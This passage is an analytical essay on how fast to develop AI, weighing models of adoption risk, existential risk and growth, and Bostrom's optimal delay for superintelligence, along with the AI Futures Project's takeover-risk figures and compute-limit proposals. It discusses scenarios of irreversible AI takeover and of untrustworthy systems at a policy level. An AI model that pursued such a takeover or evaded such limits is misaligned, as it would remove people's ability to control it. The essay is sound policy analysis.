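Suppose the new technology is twice as productive as the old one, *α* is 1, *μ* and *η* are 50%, *λ* is 10%, and *ρ* is 5%. Suppose also that the new technology improves by 2% a year and the old one by 1%. A sector should then adopt the new technology only if a disaster would cost less than about 1.2 times what the technology produces there. If several years without a disaster lower *μ* to 25%, the limit rises to 1.8 times. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage therefore adopt early, and the rest follow as evidence accumulates.

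If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead of 2%, the limit falls to about 1.1. Faster progress is a reason for slower adoption here because the damage grows along with the technology, and a sector that can't go back must bear it. The result depends entirely on this irreversibility, because if sectors could always return to the old technology, *η* would be zero and they would have no reason to wait.

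Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a new technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps but usually can't fully correct this. A limit on total compute is such a regulation, since it holds back medical research along with riskier uses. The model fits misuse and accidents better than extinction, because society in the model survives the disaster and can respond to it.

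### Whether faster progress can lower risk

Standing still may also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world that already has technologies capable of destroying it, such as nuclear weapons. They add up the risk across every level of technology the world passes through:

total risk = sum of (yearly risk at each level × years spent at that level)

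chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

If a level of technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe and the world spends 100 years there, it has about a 90% chance of surviving. Moving through twice as fast raises that chance to about 95%. Growth can also help because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall. According to the abstract of the paper's newer version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

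The argument depends on the dangerous period ending. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the example of a parent who could slow science by a year, delaying the advanced technology that makes biological catastrophes possible. If that danger would last for the rest of the child's life, the delay spares the child one year of it. If it would last only until someone invents a defence, a general slowdown postpones the defence too.

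A takeover by superintelligent AI differs from both cases because much of the risk comes from the step of building such AI, however long the world spends before or after it. Moving faster doesn't reduce that risk, but moving slower does if people use the time to make the step safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds to the danger. Supporters of pacing think both conditions hold for AI.

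Their result also concerns a speed-up of all technology, whereas compute policy changes the speed of AI in particular. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats to humanity's survival combined. Otherwise, delay tends to raise total risk, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and other new weapons.

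Readers of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2020 version of the growth argument, raised two other objections. One quoted Carl Shulman's complaint that the model treats safety policy as if all of humanity had chosen it together to maximise well-being. But real countries compete, and each may underspend on safety that mainly benefits others. Another reader expected risk to fall if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

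### How long to wait for safer AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people now alive should wait. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, launching at once raises life expectancy whenever:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

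Developing AI raises average life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, or below 33% if AI would add only 20 years of life. A person could reasonably refuse a much smaller risk, even if taking it would raise their life expectancy. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future generations, which he sets aside for later work.

His next model allows safety to improve. If *p* is the risk of launching now and *m* is the yearly death rate, and AI would make lives very long, people should keep waiting roughly as long as:

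yearly fall in *p* > *m* × (1 − *p*)

This is the break-even example again, repeated until further delay no longer pays. The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend on how dangerous AI is at the start and what proportion of the remaining risk researchers remove each year:

| Remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
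|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast safety work makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow work usually makes it pointless. The longest delays come in between.

The short delays in these models also depend on assuming a high death rate. Bostrom spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, so one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The actual rate is 0.75%, less than a third of that, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. With the actual rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from 8 months to about 11 years. It would be somewhat shorter in practice, since today's population would die faster as it aged.

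People also differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want AI soon than healthy, comfortable people do. A 75-year-old with heart disease might not survive a ten-year delay that would make very little difference to a 20-year-old. However, people who discount the future at 3% a year gain less from the promise of very long lives. If the starting risk is 50% and each year of delay removes 1% of it, discounting changes the best choice from no delay to a 29-year delay.

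### What the time would be used for

None of these models can be used to estimate how much safer AI would become in a year. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research, but he hasn't said how much he expects that to reduce the risk. Under the break-even example's assumptions, two extra years would have to reduce it by about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

The AI Futures Project supposes, "for the sake of example", that going at full speed from automated coding to systems better than top human experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With its proposed limits on risk, the chance might fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Those limits would do more than slow companies down, so the 35-point drop can't all be attributed to delay.

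If the starting risk were 75%, a one-year delay would need to remove only about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, so the estimate could be a hundred times too optimistic and the delay would still be justified. If the starting risk were 1%, the year would need to eliminate about three-quarters of it. Below 0.7%, no delay would be worthwhile unless future people count or AI would prevent fewer deaths than assumed. Most of the disagreement about delay is therefore about how dangerous AI is now, and neither 75% nor 1% comes from a record of past cases.

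The extra time could also help with problems other than alignment. Companies could protect their models from theft, which matters most before the models become dangerous. Legislatures could pass laws, although Amodei's own example of a four-year law suggests that one extra year would often be too short. The AI Futures Project also mentions safeguards against misuse and ways to soften job losses. Workers would gain little from a limit on training alone, because employers could keep replacing them with existing models. To help them, governments would have to slow adoption or use the extra years to fund retraining and income support.

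Some critics expect developers and governments to waste the time. Opponents of the pause proposed in 2023 thought safety researchers would lack the larger models they need, and MIRI's researchers think a year or two is probably far too short. Companies might also use any gain in safety to move faster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that actors who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks. Such actors might respond to better safety methods by launching sooner, which would leave everyone else no safer.

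Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. One danger is that stockpiled compute would let developers jump ahead when the limit ends. A delay is more likely to help if its rules reserve chips and staff for safety work. The AI Futures Project's safety minimum would reserve chips for this work, but a ban on new data centres would not.

### A month gained early and a month gained late

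A month of delay is probably worth more when AI systems are close to a dangerous level of capability than it is earlier. Researchers can then test the systems they are worried about, and the AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to help with alignment and governance. It also thinks the risk from moving too quickly is highest at that stage.

Bostrom assumes a similar pattern. In some of his scenarios, researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk each year before the critical systems exist. Once they can study those systems, they remove it at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, then at 25% for about a year, before progress slows again. With a starting risk of 20%, an early month removes about 0.09 percentage points and a month at the 70% rate removes 1.9, over 20 times as much. A month must remove about 0.05 points to be worthwhile, so an early month barely qualifies.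 The rates are guesses, but later months would still be more valuable than early ones as long as working on the real system helps a lot.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then pausing before deploying it widely. At a starting risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from nothing to about 16 months across the paper's eight scenarios. The paper also finds that decision-makers do better if they can respond to safety tests than if they fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years because systems that pass can launch sooner. This favours adjustable limits over a fixed-term pause.

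Waiting for the best moment has its own risks. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has become dangerous, developers may already have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. Starting early would give officials practice, set a precedent, and leave less for rivals to steal while security is weak. And if MIRI is right that capable systems may be too untrustworthy to help with alignment, months gained later lose much of their extra value.

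The AI Futures Project notes that limiting research compute to a fixed percentage gains most of the extra time at lower levels of capability, when it is worth less. Limits on chip production and data-centre construction are even harder to time, because they take months or years to affect what developers can train. A government that wanted six extra months at the most dangerous stage would need rules on how companies use the chips they already have, and inspectors in place before that stage began.
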